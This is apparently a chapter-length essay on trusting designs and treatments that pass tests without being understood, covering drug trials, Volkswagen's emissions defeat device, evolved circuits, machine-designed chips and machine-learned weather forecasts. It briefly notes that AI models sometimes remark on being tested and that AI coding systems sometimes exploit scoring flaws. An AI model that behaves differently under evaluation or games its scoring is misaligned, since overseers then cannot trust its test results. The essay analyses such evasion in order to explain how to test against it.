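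Howick argues that good comparative trials are often enough by themselves. He cites aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, which doctors use for Parkinson's disease without knowing how it works. Patients can also die while doctors wait for an explanation. In the 19th century Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures would protect mothers from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected it, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it.

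He adds that mechanisms are often misleading because the body is too complicated for anyone to be sure they have found all the relevant ones. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. A plausible explanation can make a bad treatment more dangerous because doctors prescribe it more freely.

In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson (2019) replies that cases like CAST support the thesis. Doctors had a mechanism but hadn't shown that patients who took the drugs lived longer, so by the thesis's standard they hadn't established that the drugs prolonged life. This seems right, and supporters and critics of the thesis would both have told doctors in 1988 to wait for a trial.

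Williamson's answer to the aspirin example is more contentious. He says the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Good trials can supply that evidence by ruling out chance, bias and the other explanations of a correlation. Howick had already objected that this looks circular, since it infers the mechanism from the effect that the mechanism is supposed to support. It isn't quite circular, because the trials must still rule out the alternatives. But it makes the thesis much less demanding, because if trials can provide both kinds of evidence, good trials are often nearly enough to satisfy it.

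The remaining disagreement is largely about how often trials are good enough. Williamson thinks they very rarely meet all the conditions on their own. CAST probably came close to meeting them, and regulators acted within weeks even though the investigators couldn't explain the deaths.

The two sides also differ about trials with absurd results. In 2000 a researcher took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital several years earlier and had someone pray for a random half of them. The patients in that half had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson rejects the result because science has no place for a mechanism that works backwards in time. Howick would reject it on statistical grounds, since the prayers made no significant difference to deaths and a researcher who measures enough outcomes will find a difference in some of them by luck. Both objections are good, but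 what people know about mechanisms affects which results they check closely, and they probably wouldn't have looked so hard for flaws if the treatment had been an antibiotic.

Howick does accept that a mechanism is sometimes enough. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so he thinks doctors could conclude that it would help patients breathe without running another trial. Researchers had already measured the uncertain links, and only simple mechanics remained, whereas before CAST they had not measured the link between the heart drugs' surrogate and patients' survival.

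### Where a tested result will carry over

People also use mechanisms to judge whether a result will hold for patients outside the tested range, and even a partial explanation can be a useful warning. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues point out that doctors should have suspected trouble, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers.

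One known difference in mechanism is enough to raise doubts that a result will carry over. For example, a chemical called d-limonene causes cancer in male rats through a protein found only in male rats, so cancer experts declined to extend the finding to people. It's harder to show that a result *will* carry over, because researchers must know that no important difference exists. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a related difficulty the "extrapolator's circle". To know that a drug acts in humans as it does in rats, researchers must already know a good deal about how it acts in humans, and if they know enough, they don't need the rats. Williamson replies that researchers can show the mechanisms are similar without knowing every detail.

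Such judgments can change as knowledge grows. In 2000 the same experts lowered their estimate of the cancer risk from another chemical, DEHP, because it seemed to cause tumours in rodents by a route that didn't matter in humans. By 2011 researchers had found other routes, some of which did matter in humans, and the experts raised their estimate.

Cardiologists now face this problem with flecainide. CAST tested it on people who had had heart attacks, and the investigators said they didn't know whether the results applied to others. Guidelines have since discouraged its use in patients with many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this guidance goes well beyond the evidence, and *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that the guidance has pushed patients towards other drugs with serious side effects of their own.

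The proposed mechanism supports both sides. If poor blood supply was the main problem, flecainide may be safer in patients whose arteries are clear. Fewer than half of CAST patients had undergone surgery or a balloon procedure to improve their blood supply. But if scars are dangerous by themselves, many patients with diseased heart muscle could still be at risk.

Howick and colleagues suggest a staged rollout when doctors can't settle such a question by reasoning. A staged rollout of flecainide would have needed a comparison group and a count of deaths, because the companies' records of 3,000 patients had looked reassuring.

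## Volkswagen diesels: a design that recognised its test

Between 2009 and 2015 the Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed the government's emissions test but broke its limits on the road. Software in the cars detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Nobody knew the whole mechanism behind thalidomide or the heart-rhythm drugs, but Volkswagen's engineers knew how this software worked because they had designed it, and the company hid it from the regulators.

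### A published test

The pollutants were nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which damage the lungs and help form smog. Stricter American limits took full effect with model year 2007. For cars like Volkswagen's, the limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and selling it in California required another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The emissions test took place in a laboratory, with the car's driving wheels on rollers (a dynamometer). A driver followed a set sequence of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. The main American sequence covers about 11 miles of simulated driving.

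Fixing and publishing the test sequence is useful because manufacturers know what they have to achieve, every car faces the same task, and another laboratory can repeat the result. But it also meant that Volkswagen's engineers knew in advance exactly what the car would go through. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported criticism that the EPA's predictable, outdated procedures made cheating fairly easy.

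The EPA did require manufacturers to describe and justify any device that turned the pollution controls up or down in response to speed, temperature or similar signals. A device that made the controls less effective in normal driving was legally a "defeat device" unless the manufacturer could justify it, for example as protection against engine damage, and the EPA would refuse to certify a car that had one. But the EPA largely relied on manufacturers to describe these devices honestly.

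### One mode for the test and another for the road

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel for the American market when their supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the new emissions limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. The engineers wrote software that recognised the emissions test's published speed sequences. The car ran in a mode that met the limit during a test, and in a mode with much weaker emissions controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen admitted this in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017.

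Volkswagen's cars with larger 3-litre engines injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break down NOx. Injecting enough of it all the time would have required a bigger tank, which meant a smaller boot, and more frequent refills. The company avoided both by having the software inject less urea on the road than in the test.

Some engineers objected in 2006. A senior supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

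Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. To make the software recognise tests more accurately, they had it check the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told owners and regulators that it was an improvement.

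### Three cars on the road

The discovery began with a 2011 report by European Commission researchers that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the permitted NOx on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then commissioned West Virginia University to take similar measurements in the United States. The university's team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

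The team fitted three diesel cars with a portable system that measures exhaust emissions during driving, and drove them on five routes in California. CARB also ran two of the cars through the standard test in its laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the manufacturers. The university later confirmed that the two cars with the worst results were Volkswagens.

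| Car | NOx treatment | Laboratory result (limit about 0.04 g/km) | Result on five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another manufacturer's car | Urea injection | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on a mountain road |

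The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The team had started the road tests with warm engines, so the gap couldn't be explained by cold starts, which usually raise emissions. The third car had met the limit on four of the five routes, so ordinary traffic alone didn't seem to explain the gap either.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the first car's NOx trap worked badly while the car burned soot off its particle filter. That might explain why its emissions were up to twice as high on some trips as on others, but not why they were at least 15 times the limit. The researchers also warned against generalising from three cars. Their caution was sensible, though a small sample can reveal a lot about a software fault, because a manufacturer installs the same software in every car of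 a model.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

CARB and the EPA spent more than a year running further tests and asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions about the gap. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs without disclosing the software.

The regulators made progress when they threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. A supervisor formally admitted on 3 September that the cars had a defeat device, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. Meanwhile, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents.

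Measurements had shown that something was wrong, but they couldn't show whether the cause was bad engineering or fraud. To find out, the regulators needed an explanation from Volkswagen, and they got it because they could stop the company from selling cars.

### Why more laboratory tests wouldn't have helped

CARB tested the first Volkswagen twice and the second three times, and their average results were well under the limit. More passes wouldn't have helped, because the 3/n bound doesn't carry over to the road when a car behaves differently under test.

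To see why, suppose a regulator wants to know whether a car is clean or is a cheat that recognises the test. After n passes,

odds of a cheat after n passes = odds before × (chance that a cheat passes ÷ chance that a clean car passes)^n.

A car that cheats passes the laboratory test about as reliably as a clean car does. The fraction in brackets is therefore about 1, and since 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1, repeating the test doesn't change the odds.

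Laboratory testing can increase the share of models that cheat, and repeating the test doesn't correct this. Suppose 100 models apply for approval: 80 are clean, 15 are dirty, and 5 are dirty but recognise the test. One accurate laboratory test removes the 15, which raises the cheating models' share from 5% to 5.9%. A thousand more laboratory tests would leave that share unchanged. But a road test that catches nine in ten cheating models would leave an average of 0.5 among the approved models, or about 0.6%.

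A second road test adds much more if it is done under different conditions from the first. The West Virginia team drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. On average it emitted six times the limit, but it stayed within the limit on flat stretches of motorway at a steady speed. Anyone who had measured only those stretches would have concluded that the car met the limit, however often they repeated the drive.

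It also helps if the manufacturer doesn't know when the measurement will happen, because then it can't prepare a special car or special software. An independent tester should choose the car and keep the raw results. The tester doesn't need to know how the car works, but these precautions assume that the car can't recognise the test in some other way. That is harder to assume about AI models whose outputs sometimes include remarks that they are being tested.

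### The cost to health

Nobody can identify the people whom the extra NOx killed, so researchers have to estimate how much extra pollution the cars produced, where it went, how many people breathed it and how much it raised their risk of dying. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, estimated that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States (95% interval 10 to 150), at a social cost of about $450 million. They also calculated that bringing every car into compliance by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 further early deaths. According to a summary by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, the 59 people would die 10 to 20 years early.

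*Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance* (2016) gives a second estimate, of 5 to 50 early deaths for each year the cars were in use. This roughly agrees with the first estimate of 59 deaths, which would correspond to between 15 and 20 a year for the whole fleet if the number of cars grew steadily over the sales period. Neither estimate covers Europe, where diesel cars were far more common.

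Even 150 deaths over several years would not have stood out in American health records, since more than two million Americans die each year and air pollution leaves no distinctive injury. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects partly because the defects were so unusual, but someone had to measure the Volkswagens' exhaust to discover the problem.

### Testing on the road

On 25 September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers to expect extra tests under conditions found in normal driving. Chris Grundler, an EPA official, refused to describe the tests. "They don't need to know," he said, according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

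California's experience with the 3-litre engines shows why different tests were useful. In March 2015 Audi's staff assured CARB that these engines didn't have the same problem, and CARB approved them the next day. After the scandal broke, CARB began screening all cars and light trucks with additional tests. By 2 November it had evidence of defeat devices in the 3-litre cars too, which it announced in *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi admitted it to the EPA later that month.

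Europe made a road test part of the approval process. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, writes that work on such tests had begun before the scandal, and blames the excess emissions on weak enforcement as well as weak test procedures. Under the Real Driving Emissions rules, a car carries portable equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through a mixture of town, country and motorway driving. The rules came in stages:

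- From January 2016, testers measured new diesel models on the road, but only for monitoring.
- From September 2017, new models could emit at most 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams.
- By January 2020, the maximum for new models was to fall to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams.

ICCT (2016) describes this timetable. Europe also replaced its old laboratory speed sequence. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* reports that most of the cars met the limit on the old sequence. On the new one, also in a laboratory, average emissions more than doubled for every type of NOx control, and for cars with NOx traps they rose from 40 to 210 milligrams per kilometre. This doesn't prove that the cars recognised the old sequence. The new one is more demanding, and engineers may have tuned the engines to do well on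 the test they knew, which would have caused much the same pollution on the road.

The best evidence that the reform worked comes from roadside instruments that measure the exhaust of passing cars. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) draws on such measurements across Europe from 2013 to 2023. NOx from new diesel cars fell almost to the level of petrol cars, which the article attributes to the road tests. Other things changed in the same period, including the threat of lawsuits, so the tests may not explain the whole fall. But the roadside measurements are separate from the new approval test, and they would have stayed high if manufacturers had designed cars to pass only that test.

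### What the new rules can miss

The European road test still allows emissions of up to 1.5 times the laboratory limit, and it covers temperatures only from −7°C to 35°C, so a car could pollute more on a colder day. ICCT's *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation*, published before the reform took full effect, predicted that new diesels could still emit three or more times the limit. It recommended testing in a wider range of driving conditions and spot checks on randomly chosen cars. The roadside averages suggest that emissions were lower than predicted, though an average can hide a few very dirty models. In the United States, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the possibilities nobody could rule out, and called for more measurements on the road.

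Courts also disagree about what counts as cheating. In July 2026 a High Court judge in London rejected most of the main allegations against five other manufacturers, in test cases from lawsuits by about 1.6 million people. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that she limited the term "defeat device" to devices whose intentional or impermissible purpose is to make emissions controls work differently when they sense the test. The claimants' lawyers called this much narrower than the interpretation used elsewhere in Europe. The manufacturers argued that the controls may legitimately work differently in some conditions, which is true because engines sometimes need protection.

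The American definition allows for that too, but it starts from the device's effect in normal driving and makes the manufacturer justify it. A regulator can measure that effect with equipment in the boot of a car, but has to get hold of the software or the company's emails to prove what the device is for.

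## Circuits, radio chips and detectors designed by search and machine learning

A design found by computer search can come to depend on its test conditions without anyone intending it, because the search keeps whatever scores well in those conditions. The best-known example is a circuit from 1996 that worked perfectly on one corner of one chip, partly because of components that weren't connected to it.

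### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles a second) from a 10 kHz tone, with its output settling at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought it couldn't be done. The chip's components respond in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

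Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits into its memory. The chip is a grid of cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, can combine them in a simple logical operation, and passes signals on. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell needed 18 bits, so a whole circuit was described by a string of 1,800 bits, called the genotype. There are about 10^542 such strings, far too many to try them all.

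A genetic algorithm searches a space like this by imitating breeding. Thompson's began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, measured how well the resulting circuit performed, and then made 50 new strings. It copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the best string averaging twice as many offspring as one in the middle. It usually spliced two parents together, and it randomly flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

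To score a circuit, the computer fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score, or fitness, was

fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so a circuit could use 5 volts for either tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, and Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. In earlier attempts he had only checked whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search had failed. Slightly better circuits have to score slightly higher, or the search can't select them for breeding.

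None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best of them put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 650 generations, the best circuit clearly responded differently to the two tones. By generation 3,500 its output looked right, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson ran the search to around generation 5,000 and took the best circuit. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each took about two weeks in total, while he worked on something else.

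### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit was using. He traced every path that could lead to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on one. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked just as well. This reduced the circuit to a working core of 32 cells.

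Some cells in the core had no connected path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit worse. For most of these cells the effect was small, such as an occasional unwanted pulse, but holding one of them constant damaged the circuit badly, even though the result it computed was not sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

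Researchers at Sussex later explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the routes of some important signals and seem to fine-tune tiny delays. But the researchers couldn't establish how the circuit timed the tones. Its output changes only when an input pulse ends, and within 200 nanoseconds of that point it has responded correctly to the pulse's length. Yet they couldn't detect any activity in the circuit during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved the same way. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip during each pulse.

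This partial explanation was useful even though the researchers still didn't know how the circuit told the tones apart. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, which tests lasting a few seconds are unlikely to reveal. The researchers found that each pulse returns the circuit to the same logical state within about 20 nanoseconds, so it is very unlikely to drift into a strange state after hours of use. It would have taken a great deal of time to show this by testing alone.

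### Heat, cold and other chips

While the search was running, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C. At 31°C the finished circuit had some margin, with a steady output of 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the dividing line between high and low tones far enough to cause brief errors. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of the search and slightly worse just outside it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes, overstates its fragility by reporting that it worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature.

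Moving the circuit to a different corner of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and after 100 more generations of search the best circuit was perfect again. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model. Changing chips was a substitution like the Navy's switch from lemons to limes, except that this one was tested.

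Engineers normally avoid this problem by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can affect each other, and using a clock so that every component settles at a clear "on" or "off" before other components use its output. Small differences between chips then don't affect the result. These rules leave some of the hardware's capabilities unused, and Thompson thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed. But the rules also provide a safety margin that an unconstrained search removes.

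Other researchers found similar sensitivities. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reported that the frequencies of evolved circuits depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter repeated this kind of work on modern chips. They first loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency varied by about 6%. They then evolved a circuit to send out roughly 1,000 pulses a second. It stopped working when they moved it to other chips, because it was sensitive to a difference between chips that had barely affected the hand-made oscillator.

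| Evolved circuit | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit (Thompson) | Heated to 43°C or cooled to 23.5°C | Brief errors |
| Tone circuit (Thompson) | Another corner of the chip | Score about 7% lower |
| Pulse circuit (Whitley and colleagues) | Three other chips | No output on two, about 30 times the target frequency on the third |
| Pulse circuit (Whitley and colleagues) | Heated to 62°C | Frequency rose enormously, then the output stopped until the chip cooled |

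As a remedy, Thompson planned to test every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all the chips would score well. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) developed this into a general strategy for evolving robust circuits, and later accounts say that such efforts had some success.

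A cleaner test came in 2020, when Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits that steered a small robot around obstacles (*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*). When they moved a circuit evolved on the top half of a chip to the bottom half, the robot spun on the spot. Circuits from all ten runs failed in a similar way. They then repeated the search, testing each candidate at random on one half or the other, and all ten runs produced circuits that worked on both. This is good evidence that a search will find a general solution if the tests require one. The team had only one such chip, so they couldn't check whether the circuits would work on another.

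They also found that the circuits depended partly on which other circuits the computer had tested just before them, something few people would have thought to test for. While evolving circuits to tell apart two spoken words, they saw scores climb and then suddenly collapse. Some circuits did better after repeated testing, most likely because stray charge was accumulating on the chip, and they lost the advantage when a new candidate discharged it. The team solved this by loading random configurations between tests.

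### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, put an evolved antenna design into orbit in March 2006. Its three satellites, each about 25 kilograms, were to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings for three months. Each carried two antennas, which had to be small and light and work well in a wide range of directions. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how they evolved one.

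Their genotype was a short program for bending wire, with instructions such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle". They tested candidates in a simulator instead of building each one. The score multiplied three penalties together, and lower was better:

F = reflection × gain error × weak spots.

The first term measures how much of the signal the antenna reflects instead of transmitting. The second measures how far the signal strength falls short of the target in each direction, and the third counts the directions where the signal is unacceptably weak.

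Simulation protected the antenna from the main problem with Thompson's circuit. A simulated wire has no manufacturing quirks for the search to exploit, so a design that worked for one antenna should work for every accurate copy. But the simulator could be wrong. Linden usually ran promising designs through a second, more accurate simulator before building them, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004).

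The team built the two best antennas and submitted them for flight qualification, which checks whether hardware is fit for launch and space. During these tests NASA changed the orbit, so the satellites also needed a usable signal straight overhead. The first design had four identical arms, whose symmetry left a blind spot there. Although the antenna's shape was hard to explain, the engineers knew enough about antennas in general to see that the new orbit had taken this one outside its tested range.

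They switched to a single arm and banned branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely. They also replaced the third penalty with one that favoured an even signal all the way round, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new design and a prototype. NASA tested the prototype in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved ones 93%, and one of each 80%. NASA then installed flight-qualified copies on the satellites, and *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes them as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

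The evolved antenna was fairly easy to trust without an explanation. It only had to send and receive at two known frequencies, it had no moving parts or memory, and engineers could measure its signal in every direction that mattered. Thompson's circuit was harder to check because nobody knew which conditions might affect it.

### Radio chips with random-looking metal

At the very high frequencies used in car radar and fast wireless links, the shape of the metal on a radio chip determines how signals move through it. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes, such as spirals, and adjust them. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the area into small squares and uses a computer to choose which ones have metal.

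The obstacle is how long each pattern takes to evaluate. An accurate simulation has to solve the equations of electromagnetism for the whole layout, and a search may need many thousands of simulations. The Princeton group therefore simulated a large collection of random patterns once and trained a neural network on the results. This network, called an emulator, predicts how much of a signal entering at one point will come out at each of the others. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, so a search program can try huge numbers of patterns and produce a design in minutes. The group had a high-frequency amplifier manufactured with parts designed this way, and its measurements, published in 2024, showed that the amplifier worked over a wide band of frequencies.

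Sengupta has said that these structures can work better than conventional ones, but that people can't really understand them. The physics is known, and in a conventional design an engineer can point to a spiral and say that it stores energy in a magnetic field. But in a random-looking pattern, every patch of metal affects many others, so no patch has a separate function. The simulation is the only complete account of how the pattern works.

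He has also warned that the tools make faulty designs, which human engineers have to correct. One reason to expect this is that a search tends to pick designs whose performance the emulator overestimates. Suppose 10,000 patterns are equally good, and the emulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The pattern with the highest predicted performance would look about 19% better than it really is, because the search picked the largest overestimate out of 10,000. (Searches can also exploit flaws in the scoring, as AI systems that write code sometimes do.) The remedy is to run the winning designs through a full simulation before manufacturing them.

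*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, design chip components without the emulator. Their program starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral and adds or removes one small block of metal at random. It runs a full simulation after every change, keeps the change if performance improves, and otherwise undoes it. Chenna's designs use up to seven layers of metal, compared with one in Princeton's earlier designs. He estimates that one component can have 10^324 possible layouts, and that generating enough examples to train a neural network on them would take decades.

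Tower Semiconductor, a commercial factory, has made the chips by its standard process. One is an amplifier for car radar frequencies that converts more than 30% of the power it uses into signal. Another, presented in 2026, amplifies faint incoming signals in bands used for 5G phones. Gruet reports that design now takes days or a couple of weeks instead of six months to a year. Chenna says that nobody on the project can yet explain why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can't say why the computer's designs are better than his. These claims come from the university's own article, but other laboratories can measure a finished chip without knowing how it was designed.

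### From one working chip to millions

A prototype shows whether the simulator was roughly right about that design, but it gives very little information about other copies. By the exact version of the calculation behind the rule of three, a design that works on the only chip tried could still fail on up to 95% of chips. Success on ten out of ten chips would lower that bound only to 26%. The chips also have to be ones the search never used. If Thompson had evolved a circuit on ten chips, it would have been expected to work on those ten.

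Engineers who know that heat, supply voltage and small manufacturing errors usually cause trouble can test a few chips at the extremes of each instead of hundreds at random. That knowledge comes from conventional circuits, but it would probably carry over quite well to the new radio chips, because their searches relied on simulated metal and not on the quirks of one chip. It would have been less reliable for a circuit that depended on unconnected cells.

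Simulation can cover many more conditions than a laboratory, and varying those conditions makes it a better guide to real behaviour. When Garvie and colleagues evolved their robot controllers, they connected the real chip to a simulated robot in a simulated arena. They measured the noise in the real robot's sensors and motors and added the same amount to the simulation, so that no controller could rely on exact values. The real robot then scored 93% to 96% of what it had scored in simulation. It was a little slower than expected where the arena floor wasn't level, because the simulated floor was flat.

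A phone company would need to know how an amplifier performs in a hot car, with an old battery and after years of use. Factories routinely test chips before shipping them, so a design that fails on 5% of chips can still be a good product if the factory finds and discards the bad ones. The more worrying faults appear only in conditions that the factory test doesn't include.

### Detectors that exist only in simulation

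Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as the collision of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre tunnels and measuring minute changes in their relative lengths. Noise limits how faint a wave it can detect, and physicists have spent decades finding better arrangements of lasers and mirrors.

Mario Krenn, a physicist then at Germany's Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, worked with Rana Adhikari of Caltech to search for gravitational-wave detector designs by computer. Their program starts with a large general layout of optical parts and adjusts the strength and position of each to reduce the simulated noise. In 2025 the team published 50 designs that, in simulation, beat the best human plans for a next-generation detector. The best could increase the volume of space in which a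 detector can find events by up to 50 times. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the detector's range would be about 3.7 times as long.

Nobody has built any of these detectors. LIGO cost around a billion dollars, so building even one full-size prototype would be a major decision, and testing many copies isn't feasible. The evidence for the designs is therefore only as good as the simulation, which includes realistic limits on factors such as laser power but can't include problems nobody has anticipated.

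Here an explanation can partly substitute for a prototype. According to Adhikari, an early output added a three-kilometre ring in which light would circulate before reaching the sensor. It looked absurd, and the physicists took months to understand it. They found that the ring would reduce quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Adhikari thinks it could have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive. The old theory gave physicists a reason, independent of the simulator, to believe the ring would reduce noise, but it didn't show whether they could keep the ring's mirrors aligned. Some of the 50 designs still have no explanation, and the team published them partly so that others could look for one.

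Smaller experiments can be tested in a laboratory. Another of Krenn's programs generated an unexpectedly simple design for entangling two particles of light that had never interacted, which means linking their properties in a way that only quantum physics allows. Physicists worked out why it should work, and in 2024 a team in Nanjing built it and confirmed that it did. The detector designs could at least be partly tested on Caltech's 40-metre prototype of LIGO, which physicists use to try out new techniques. The prototype is too small to hold a three-kilometre ring, but tests there might show whether the principle works with real mirrors.

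## Weather forecasts made by machine learning

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, whereas a gravitational-wave detector that exists only in simulation may not get a real test for decades. Since 2025, the main European and American weather centres have issued forecasts from neural networks that don't use the equations of physics. These forecasts are better than physics-based ones on most measures, but they have often been worse at predicting record-breaking weather.

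### Equations and examples

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Instruments leave large gaps, so forecasters combine instrument readings with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. This process is called data assimilation, and the resulting estimate is called the analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses about 60 million observations for each analysis. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid, with points about 9 kilometres apart in ECMWF's case. It uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions at each point will change over a few minutes, and repeats this until the forecast covers about two weeks.

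ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the same analysis but doesn't use the equations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Repeating this step 40 times, with each prediction fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast.

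The developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2022 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. For each moment in the archive, the network predicted the weather six hours later, and the training program adjusted the network to reduce its average squared error. They then trained it on runs of up to three days, so that it learned to work from its own predictions. Training takes about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on a single chip. According to ECMWF's launch announcement (2025), a forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy that the physics model uses.

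Nobody can say in detail how the network gets from one weather map to the next, though physicists know the laws that the atmosphere follows. The network's accuracy is also surprising. AIFS had 44 years of records to learn from, but *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records.

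Early versions of AIFS also made obvious mistakes, such as predicting negative rainfall. They sometimes predicted more rain from showers and thunderstorms than in total. The developers added a final step that turns negative amounts into zero and treats showery rain as a fraction of the total. They used this step during training, and it accounted for most of the improvement in the rain forecasts.

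### How ECMWF and the US adopted the models

ECMWF introduced AIFS in stages. The developers tested it on past weather left out of its training data, and compared its forecasts with direct observations as well as with analyses (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*). The observations matter because the analyses come partly from the physics model. From October 2023, ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day as a public experiment, alongside the physics model. It made AIFS operational, with round-the-clock support, on 25 February 2025. Version 1.1 followed on 27 August to correct a problem with rain forecasts in the first operational version.

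Moldovan and colleagues compared version 1.1 with the physics model on the weather of 2023.

| Quantity | AIFS compared with the physics model |
|---|---|
| Large-scale pressure and temperature patterns | As accurate 12 to 24 hours further ahead |
| Daily rainfall overall | As accurate about a day further ahead |
| Rain above 10 mm | Worse, and predicted too rarely |
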